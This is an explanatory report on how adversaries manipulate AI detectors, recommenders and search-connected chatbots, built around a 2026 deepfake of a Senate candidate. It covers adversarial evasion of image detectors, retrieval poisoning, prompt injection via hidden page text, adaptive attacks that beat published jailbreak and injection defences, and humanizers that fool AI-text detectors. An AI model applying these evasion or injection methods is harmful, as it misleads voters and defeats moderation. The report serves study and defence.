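# How adversaries manipulate the AI systems that filter, rank and summarise information

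## Which systems are attacked, and what makes them and their users vulnerable?

Software shapes much of what people read and watch online. Some programs remove or label posts, some rank them, and others summarise web pages. Nearly all of them use machine learning, so their behaviour comes from patterns in example data rather than rules written by a programmer. People who want to spread falsehoods or hide true information can look for cases where those patterns fail. A fake video from the 2026 US midterm elections went through most of these kinds of system in about a day.

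### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted two videos of a man who claimed to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, and falsely accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012. The account used the name of a real former pupil. In *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), Lead Stories reports that the former pupil told its reporters by telephone that he was not the man on screen and that Talarico had never harmed him. He guessed that someone had made the video from pictures on his Facebook page. The reporters also ran both videos through a commercial AI-detection tool, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated.

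By then the videos had drawn more than 850,000 views in 24 hours. The threat-intelligence company Alethea gave that figure to The New York Times, according to *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), a report from the activist outlet YAC News. One person can view a video twice, and bots can view it too, so retellings that report the views as a number of people may overstate the audience. Four days before the Talarico videos appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts on fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). That doesn't establish that bots inflated the Talarico count, but it is a good reason to treat 850,000 as the upper limit of the first day's audience for those posts.

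X took down the original posts and suspended the account. A week later, the Associated Press found copies still online, some with hundreds of shares (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, MPR News, 2026). Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, had attributed the videos with high confidence to a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516. The public evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The videos resemble the group's earlier work, and Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing them had shared Storm-1516 material before. In 2024 the group pushed a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

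The following morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results, and the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. These findings appear in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a November 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Someone had accused Talarico by then, but an answer that repeats the accusation without saying that it rests on a fake video misleads the person who asked.

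It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots at all. Brandt thinks it may have benefited from them by accident. The answers were also replies to a monitor's test questions, so they show what a voter who asked that morning would have read, but not how many voters asked.

### From a post to a belief

Between the person who makes a falsehood and the person who believes it there are several links, and a different kind of system works at each:

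1. Someone makes the material and posts it.
2. A detector may check it. A detector is a model that sorts content or accounts into classes, such as AI-made or human-made, fake or real. It can err by flagging a harmless item (a false positive) or by passing a harmful one (a false negative).
3. A recommender chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. It learns this from engagement signals, which are recorded actions such as likes, replies, blocks and watch time.
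4. A search-connected chatbot retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. AI Overview counts as one here, though it has the form of a box above the search results.
5. A person reads the result and believes it, or an AI agent reads it and acts on it.

Each link can fail on its own. In the Talarico case, the detector that Lead Stories used scored the videos above 99%, and the man they impersonated called them "very bad AI", but the score came after the videos had been spreading for most of a day. An accurate detector therefore does little to make a platform safe unless the platform runs it early and acts on the result. Chatbots are not a reliable substitute. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots during 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-made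 images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves.

A falsehood can also skip links in the chain. People can see the video in a friend's message without the recommender, or come across the claim by asking Gemini without using X. Suspending one account, which cuts the chain at the second link, therefore does little about copies that have already reached the fourth.

### Brittleness

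Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail sharply when inputs differ from those it was built on, above all when an opponent chooses them. Inputs also change all the time without an opponent. Phone makers alter their cameras, platforms compress files in new ways, slang changes, and new video generators leave different traces from old ones. A detector trained on last year's videos will make more mistakes on this year's. But no opponent chooses where those mistakes occur, and the developer can measure them by labelling a fresh sample and can usually repair much of the damage by retraining.

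An opponent may use the same kinds of change that occur in ordinary use. Platforms compress every uploaded video, for example, but an operator can compress one video twenty times at different settings and keep the version that scores lowest on the detector. A detector's average error rate describes its performance well when inputs change in ordinary ways, because those changes occur more or less without regard to the detector. The average is almost useless for predicting performance against an opponent who searches for inputs that the detector gets wrong.

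A filter that catches 98% of fake videos in a random sample can still fail almost every time against an operator who needs only one fake to get through. Suppose the operator posts 200 versions of the same fake. On average four get through, and if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Real misses are not independent. A filter that catches one version will often catch its near copies, which lowers the chance, but an operator who studies the versions that get through and makes more like them raises it again.

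### Epistemic vulnerability

A chatbot's error does harm only if someone relies on it. The harm therefore also depends on epistemic vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in how a person or an AI agent decides what to believe, such as trusting the top search result.

For people, these weaknesses are mostly sensible habits. Nobody can check everything, the top search result is usually fine, and a newspaper is usually more careful than a stranger. Influence operations have long tried to work through sources their audience already trusts. The Council on Foreign Relations article lists Russian examples: a false persona who placed articles on independent news sites in 2016, real freelance journalists whom Russia recruited without their knowledge in 2020, and payments to prominent right-leaning American influencers in 2024. Ahmed recounts a similar attempt in 2026, when Iranian operatives used ChatGPT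 to invent seven reporters and sought to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets before OpenAI stopped them. Brandt describes the chatbot as the newest channel of this sort, because it gives planted content "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves, have weaknesses of their own. An agent might, for example, read documents and then change a company's security settings. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, asks why handing work to an agent should be riskier than handing it to a colleague, since nobody can see inside a colleague's head either. The paper is about software security, but two of its answers apply to information in general. First, an attacker who wants to mislead a colleague has to deceive a person, and organisations train their staff against that. To mislead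 an agent, it can be enough to influence any document it retrieves, which takes fewer resources and is less familiar. Second, colleagues hedge, escalate and admit ignorance in ways that the people around them have learned to read, while current AI systems write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds. Their calibration, the match between the confidence they express and how often they are right, is poor.

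The number of people misled depends on both how often a system errs (its brittleness) and how readily its users believe it (their epistemic vulnerability). If 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a rumour, it repeats the falsehood in 5% of its answers, and half the readers believe what they read, 25 people are misled. If the developer then halves the error rate, but readers check less and all of them believe the answer, 25 people are still misled. These figures are invented, but the worry is real, because chatbots often deserve trust, and that gives readers less reason to suspect a wrong answer. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods and did so better than search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

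When an AI agent reads sources in place of a person, there may be no one checking them. For example, one model retrieves a planted page and writes about it, a second summarises what the first wrote, and a person receives the error presented as a finding.

### Ways in

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output, without changing the model itself. Examples include re-editing a fake video until a detector classifies it as genuine, or misspelling a forbidden word to get spam past a filter. The next section explains the mathematics of why small changes to an input can have such a large effect on a learned detector. The Talarico videos show no sign of evasion, given their scores above 99%.

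Poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that its later output changes. Poisoning training data is slow because the attacker has to wait for a developer to collect the material and train on it, whereas poisoning what a chatbot retrieves can take only hours. The Talarico claim almost certainly reached the chatbots by retrieval, because a day is far too short for a developer to train and release a large model. The claim had the effect of poisoning, but it is unclear whether Storm-1516 intended that. The group's earlier work does include sites that pose as local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times", and chatbots had failed to recognise these as propaganda by July 2024, as Lawfare reports.

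Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it and treat it as an instruction. A web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI system summarising the page to praise a certain product. This can work because a chatbot receives its developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved page as one run of text, and relies only on habits learned in training to separate instructions from other material. Unlike a poisoned page, which supplies false claims for the model to repeat, an injected page is meant to change what the model does. The public record of the Talarico case contains no evidence of injection.

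The case involved a data void, a topic on which so little reliable information exists that whatever has been published fills the results. On 21 October Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for Talarico's name together with "former student" and "video", and found no matching reports from established outlets. Breaking news creates data voids because reporters need time to cover it. An invented event also creates one, because honest journalists can't have reported it beforehand. The assault never happened, so on the first morning the fabricated story was the only account of it. Search engines had the same problem in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on topics with little authoritative coverage. Brandt recommends that chatbots flag thin sourcing, as many search engines do. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, and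 Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete". The companies therefore knew about the weakness in general terms, but their products still repeated the claim.

### What an attacker knows, pays and wants

Attackers differ in how much they can see. Those with white-box access have the model's internals, meaning its architecture and the learned numbers (called weights) that determine its output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight detector has this access and can calculate which change to a file will lower its score fastest. Attackers with black-box access see only outputs, so they have to submit something, read the result and try again. If they see a score such as 99.1%, they can check whether their last edit helped, but they learn far less from a bare "removed" or "not removed". Anyone who offers a detector to the public therefore faces a dilemma, because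 a forger can read the same score as a fact-checker. Attackers with neither kind of access can practise on a similar model of their own and hope that the result carries over.

The effort an attack takes depends on the method. Black-box evasion takes repeated attempts, and the platform may close some of the attacker's accounts along the way. Poisoning a training set takes patience, and the material may not get in. Filling a data void takes little more than publishing first, but the advantage lasts only until reporters catch up, which took about a day in this case.

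The Talarico operation looks cheap. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes an X account that someone opened in September and left alone for a month, fifteen bots that shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers that then picked it up. The report comes from a partisan newsletter and lacks confirmation elsewhere, but everything it describes could be done on a small budget. AI saves the operator the trouble of finding a performer, but it wasn't essential. The 2024 video about Walz, which the AI Incident Database calls a "cheap fake" (an impersonation made without AI), reportedly reached millions.

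Attackers most often want to spread a claim. For this they need a false negative from the detector, so that it passes the item, and they need the recommender and the chatbot to show it to users. Suppressing a claim requires the opposite error. An attacker might get true posts flagged as false or as spam, or flood a topic with so many posts that accurate reports fall in the rankings. A third aim is to destroy trust in all of these systems and in the people who check them. Almost any noticeable error can serve this aim, including a detector labelling a real video as fake.

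Outsiders can't easily tell the aims apart. Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, describes fake clips in which Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter who had exposed a Russian network called Matryoshka, seems to retract her reporting. Shalev infers that the operators expect to be exposed and no longer mind, which would make the clips an attack on trust. But the clips could just as plausibly be an attempt to bury her story.

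## Why do learned detectors fail against an opponent who adapts?

A learned detector represents an item as a list of numbers, called features. The features of an image might be its pixel values, and those of an account might include its age and number of followers. The detector combines the features into a score and flags the item if the score reaches a fixed threshold. The 99.1% that Lead Stories got for one of the Talarico videos was such a score. Training adjusts how the features are combined until most of the harmful examples score above the threshold and most of the harmless ones score below it. To evade the detector, an attacker has to get an item's score below the threshold while keeping the item fit for its purpose.

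### Many small changes

The simplest detector is linear. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most a small amount ε. The score falls furthest if they lower every feature that has a positive weight and raise every feature that has a negative one. Each change then lowers the score by ε times the size of that weight, so the total shift is

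ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a detector has 1,000 features with weights of size 0.1, and an attacker changes each feature by ε = 0.01, each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0. An item that scored 0.6 above the threshold now scores 0.4 below it.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.01, the shift in the score averages zero, and its typical size is about 0.03 (0.001 × √1,000). An attacker who chooses the directions can therefore shift the score about 32 times as far with the same amount of change. When the weights are of equal size, this ratio is √n for n features, so for an image with a million pixel values it would be 1,000. This is why a detector can handle random noise well and still be easy to attack.

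Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. They then made each pixel lighter or darker, whichever increased the classifier's error, by a quarter of the range from black to white. It got 99% of these altered digits wrong, although people could still read them.

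Newer image detectors also withstand random changes much better than chosen ones. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-made images and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random AI-made image a higher score than a random real one (0.5 is guessing). Random noise lowered the average AUROC by 10% to 16%, depending on the amount, while chosen changes with the same maximum size lowered it by 65% to 87%. When the attackers had access to a detector's internals and could move each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 steps, the AUROC of every detector fell to 0.05 or less. They altered the real images as well as the fakes, so a value near zero means the detector now rated nearly all the real images as more artificial than the fakes.

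These detectors are deep networks, which are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear argument explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks behave linearly enough for it to apply. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable, and describes a rival explanation based on "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to tell the classes apart but that an attacker can easily alter. The linear sum proves that small changes can add up in a very simple model, but it is probably not a full account of deep networks.

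### Attacks that carry over

Changes that an attacker develops on a practice model often fool the real target too, because they only have to point in roughly the right direction. In the example above, suppose the target's weights have the same sign as the practice model's for 750 of the 1,000 features and the opposite sign for the other 250. Changes to the 750 lower the target's score by 0.75 and changes to the 250 raise it by 0.25, so the attack still lowers the score by 0.5, half of what it would with perfect knowledge.

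Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights because they pick up the same regularities in the data. As evidence, they reported that when altered digits fooled both a deep network and a simple linear model, the two gave the same wrong answer 85% of the time.

Attacks carry over better between similar models. Several of the detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues tested use CLIP, a general-purpose vision model, to extract their features. Changes computed on one CLIP-based detector cut the AUROC of the other CLIP-based ones by at least 78%, but reduced the AUROC of two detectors with a different design by less than 6%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can instead compute changes that fool several models at once. When the researchers did this with six of seven detectors, the AUROC of the seventh fell by 55% to 98%, depending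 on which one they had left out. Five recent detectors that weren't used to build the attack did better on the whole, with drops of 20% to 81%.

Commercial detectors are vulnerable too. In the same paper, Sightengine's detector rated a well-known fake image from 2023 as fake with 70% confidence. After the researchers altered the image using changes computed on an academic detector, Sightengine's detector rated it real with 91% confidence.

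Avoiding training on labelled examples doesn't help much. Some detectors instead test how closely part of an image generator can rebuild a picture, on the theory that it rebuilds AI-made pictures better. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports an attack computed without using any particular detector. The same altered images substantially lowered the AUROC of all three detectors tested, most of all when the attack and the detector used the same generator part.

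### Shortcuts

Some detectors are easy to mislead because they never learned the intended task. Training reinforces any pattern that separates the examples, including patterns that exist only because of how the examples were collected. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

File compression is the best-documented case. Many collections of training images store the real photographs as JPEG files, which lose some detail, and the AI-made images as PNG files, which don't. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on one such collection, GenImage, partly learned to detect JPEG compression. Compressing AI-made images made the detectors much more likely to call them natural. To rule out the possibility that compression had only erased the generator's traces, the researchers also tested real photographs stored as PNG files, which have no such traces.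 One detector recognised 80% of these as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so it must have been treating compression itself as a sign of authenticity. Removing the differences in compression and image size from the training data raised accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

Differences in file format can still distort tests of image detectors, despite an earlier warning. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that the file header alone was enough to separate real faces from AI-made ones in one of their own test sets, which had 2,000 faces. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a test on GenImage in which heavy compression appeared to improve detection, but much of that improvement disappeared once all the images had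 the same format.

Detectors of false stories and fake accounts also rely on shortcuts. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) argues that misinformation detectors often rely on sentiment, source or style, and reports substantial drops in performance for seven detectors across 16 benchmarks when those cues no longer matched the truth. For Twitter bots, *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that very simple rules score highly on widely used datasets, probably because of how researchers had gathered and labelled the accounts.

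A shortcut inflates the detector's test results, because the test data usually come from the same collection and contain the same accidental pattern. It also gives the attacker something easy to change. The attacker can rewrite a false story in the flat tone of a news agency without changing the false claim, or save a fake photograph as a JPEG in a second. Most platforms compress uploads anyway, so an attacker may benefit from a compression shortcut without knowing that it exists.

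### When people respond to the rule

Even a real pattern can stop working once people know that a detector uses it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, parents would buy books to get their children in. The paper models this as a game with two moves. A "Jury" commits to a rule, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule then decides whether to alter their features, which takes money or effort. The Jury does well if its decisions match what the Contestants were like before any changes.

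In the model, rejection is worth −1 to a Contestant and acceptance +1, so anyone facing rejection will pay up to 2 to be accepted. Suppose each book costs 0.02 and the school wants to admit families that start with at least 100 books. If it sets the bar at 100, any family with one book can buy the other 99 for 1.98, and the rule becomes almost useless. If it sets the bar at 199, a family with 100 books will buy 99 more, but a family with 99 would have to spend 2.00 and doesn't bother. The rule again picks out the right families, but honest families must now buy books they won't read.

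This suggests that a detector should rely on features that spammers can't fake without losing something. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. Spammers can freely change the number of words or capital letters, but removing a web link or telephone number defeats the purpose of the advertisement. A classifier that accounted for how much spammers would lose by each change beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed losses were somewhat wrong. However, the researchers simulated the gaming, and real spammers could make changes that the model leaves out, such as putting the telephone number in a picture.

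Secrecy offers some protection, but rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them by watching which items pass. Developers also can't always calculate the best rule in advance. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general costs even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under another standard assumption, it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours. These proofs concern the hardest cases, and efficient methods exist when costs have a simple structure, as with the books.

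### Tests against old attacks

Developers usually test a defence on a collection of known attacks. These attacks worked against earlier systems, and their makers knew nothing of the new defence. A defence can pass by recognising features of those particular attacks, such as a typical phrase or noise pattern, which the next attacker will leave out. Security researchers therefore ask for adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how the defence works and designs attacks to beat it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that retrieve documents, restates the standard view that a test using only attacks older than the defence "establishes nothing". That is a little strong, since failing such a test is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence that the defence will stop new attacks.

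The clearest recent demonstration concerns defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it should refuse. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search as well as human testers, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12. They deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defences can be beaten and not what it would cost an ordinary spammer. (A later section takes up attackers' costs when several defences work together.)

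Image detectors have often had even less testing. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 against an attack that other researchers had published in 2024. None of the detectors' own papers had included this test. The attack adjusts an image generator until its pictures fool a stand-in detector, so the pictures contain no added noise. Six detectors classified between 49% and 66% of the test images correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The seventh, D³, got 82%.

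D³ got only 81% on comparison images that came from the same family of generator but had not been optimised against a detector. For D³ at least, unfamiliar images rather than the attack seem to explain the whole drop from the accuracy its makers reported. Shahjahan and colleagues also propose a redesign that raises D³ from 82% to 97% on the attack images. But that result is against existing attacks, and an attacker who studies the redesign may do better. They point out that attackers can respond to a retrained detector by retraining their stand-in.

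For AI-written text there is also a theoretical bound on how well any detector can do, which the next section explains.

### Rare harms

Even modest evasion does a lot of damage when harmful posts are rare. Suppose 1 post in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 200,000 posts, it catches 190 of the 200 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 199,800 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, although both of its error rates look low.

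| Case (200,000 posts, 200 harmful) | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No evasion | 190 | 1,998 | 8.7% |
| Evasion halves the catch rate | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Platform lowers the threshold to catch 95% again | 190 | 5,994 | 3.1% |

If evasion halves the catch rate, under 5% of flags are correct. A human moderator then has to check about 22 flags to find one harmful post, up from about 12. The total number of flags falls by only 4%, from 2,188 to 2,093, so a platform that monitors flag volume might not notice the change. The last row assumes that lowering the threshold restores the catch rate but triples the false positives. The actual increase depends on the detector, but any lower threshold flags more harmless posts, so the attacker's evasion also harms the people who wrote them.

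### Limits on real attackers

Many security practitioners think that worst-case research overstates the danger. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. An attacker can use a gradient to find which small change to each feature would move the score fastest. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from computing gradients. They also examined the roughly 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most of these looked unlike anything in the training data, and in a sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

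Attackers also get less information than many experiments assume. In Facebook's spam system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, the early layers block accounts that try many variations. The system's response is delayed and combines the effects of several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, likewise found that research often gives the attacker access that is rare in practice. But an attacker doesn't always need many attempts. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied on its knowledge of phishing. Attackers can also replace the gradient with random trial and error, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out, though they would probably need more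 attempts.

The altered item must also remain useful to the attacker. A spam message earns nothing without its link, and a fake photograph covered in visible speckle may persuade nobody. Eddoubi and colleagues don't claim their changes are invisible, and the larger ones clearly distort the image. Most platforms would also apply lossy compression, which can weaken an attack, but the team saved its images without it.

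The evidence about what attackers do is weaker than it looks. Evasions that nobody notices are rarely reported, so an incident database will miss the most successful ones. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it left out any that the detector had passed with high confidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients against systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a newer survey.

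Most attackers probably use simple methods, because these take little effort and often work. The worst-case figures are therefore a poor forecast of how often a detector will fail in ordinary use. Platforms still have reason to worry, though, since the old tricks in the phishing sample were enough to make a modern detector's result uncertain.

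## How reliable are detectors of AI-made text, images and video under attack?

Detectors of AI-written text face a limit that better engineering can't remove. If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could tell the two apart from the words alone. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a bound on how well any detector can do.

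### The bound for text and the reply to it

The bound uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much AI and human text differ. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text falls in the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

The texts that a detector flags form one such set. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Adding this up over all possible thresholds gives a ceiling on the AUROC, here the chance that an AI text scores above a human one:

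AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where guessing gets 0.5. A teacher who is willing to wrongly flag 1% of human essays would then catch at most 21% of the AI ones. To catch 90% at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The bound is a theorem, but it implies that detection will get harder only if better models have a smaller TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume this and offer some evidence for it. TV fell as models grew, both in a small artificial language and across four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose vocabulary they had reduced to five symbols. Both setups differ greatly from modern chatbots, which companies train to give polished, helpful answers rather than to imitate the average human writer. A stronger chatbot therefore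 need not write more like a person unless someone asks it to.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the ceiling on detector performance rises when a detector sees more text. As it gets more samples from one source, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as the TV for a single sample isn't zero. In their result, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample value, so halving the TV quadruples the number needed.

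Suppose 60% of an AI system's posts and 40% of people's posts contain a certain habit of phrasing, and the posts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and a guess based on one post is right 60% of the time. Checking whether most posts from the same account have the habit gives the right answer about 85% of the time with 25 posts and about 98% with 100. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the AI text reduced another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still improved detection.

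The reply assumes that all the samples come from the same kind of source. Its basic version also treats them as independent, while a second version allows related samples but needs more of them. Both describe the best possible detector, which would have the exact probability of a human or the model producing each text. A platform judging an account with hundreds of posts comes fairly close to these conditions, unless the account's operator writes some of the posts by hand. A teacher with only one essay to judge can't use the result.

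### Text detectors against disguised text

TV is large for current chatbots when nobody tries to disguise their text. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words and on passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a short prompt. Each detector caught at least 99% of the AI passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. By the bound above, results this good are possible only if TV is close to 1.

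Detectors catch less AI-made text when it imitates a particular author's style. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results overall and 24% to 29% in scientific writing.

Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human, can weaken detection far more. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran passages from four language models through the humanizer StealthGPT. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used another, Undetectable AI, on abstracts that a language model had written or rewritten.

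| Test and disguise | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Imas: StealthGPT | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Near 0% on long passages, more on short ones |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0–3% | About half or more in most genres |
| Epoch AI: imitating an author | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues: Undetectable AI | Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–98% |
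| | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% |

The tests used different texts and detector versions, so the last column doesn't show a trend over time. But Pangram's success against one humanizer was clearly a poor predictor of its success against another.

A humanizer's advantage may not last either. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanizers against seven commercial detectors. In October 2026, the average probability the detectors gave that a human wrote the text ranged from 13% for the least effective humanizer to 96% for the most effective. The least effective was Undetectable AI, which had beaten both detectors in the test by Karr and colleagues. Detector companies may have trained on its output in the meantime. The type of text could also explain some of the difference, because the leaderboard used essays, blog posts and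 emails, while the earlier test used abstracts.

Humanizing often damages the content. Wang and colleagues found that each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, but ten of the tools altered a number or a name in at least 20% of the documents. These changes are a problem for a student or a journalist but may not matter to someone spreading a false story.

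Free detectors are easier to fool than the commercial ones. In the same study, four of them had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.69 on humanized versions of US government texts. A general-purpose model asked who had written the text reached 0.86, but it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-made.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light paraphrasing by a small language model made AI text easier to detect, probably because the second model added patterns of its own, while heavy paraphrasing cut the share of AI text that one detector caught from 99.5% to 67.5%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a defence that made detection worse: paraphrasing every document first and scoring the paraphrase, whose wording the attacker can't control. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 because paraphrasing erased much of the difference between human and AI writing.

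### Who gets wrongly flagged

People who use AI only to edit their own work run a high risk of being flagged. When Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. They had the model rewrite the abstracts, not just correct the grammar, and some universities might forbid such help. Even so, the detectors flagged these polished abstracts far more often than abstracts that were AI-generated and then humanized.

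The same detectors flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Some of the recent authors may have used AI without saying so, so nobody can tell how many of these flags were mistakes.

The best-known complaint about text detectors is that they misjudge people who write in a second language. In a 2023 study, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from an English test for foreign students. The essays that all seven flagged used especially predictable wording. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native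 writers and 3.2% for native speakers across six experiments.

False positive rates vary widely between detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rate was 0% for one detector, 25% for another and 100% for a third. After human editors revised the same manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The study shows that style affects the score, but it had no native-speaker group, so it does not show how large the gap between native and non-native speakers is.

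Evidence for other groups is more limited. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Because the detector is so old, these results are weak evidence about current products.

The leading commercial detectors probably wrongly flag non-native writers less often than the 2023 ones did, but the tests above don't settle it. The human passages that Epoch AI used came from established authors, and Karr and colleagues did not study multilingual writers as a group. Even a detector that wrongly flagged none of 495 passages could have a false positive rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, a university that checks 50,000 essays written without AI each year would accuse about 300 innocent students.

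### Deepfakes outside the laboratory

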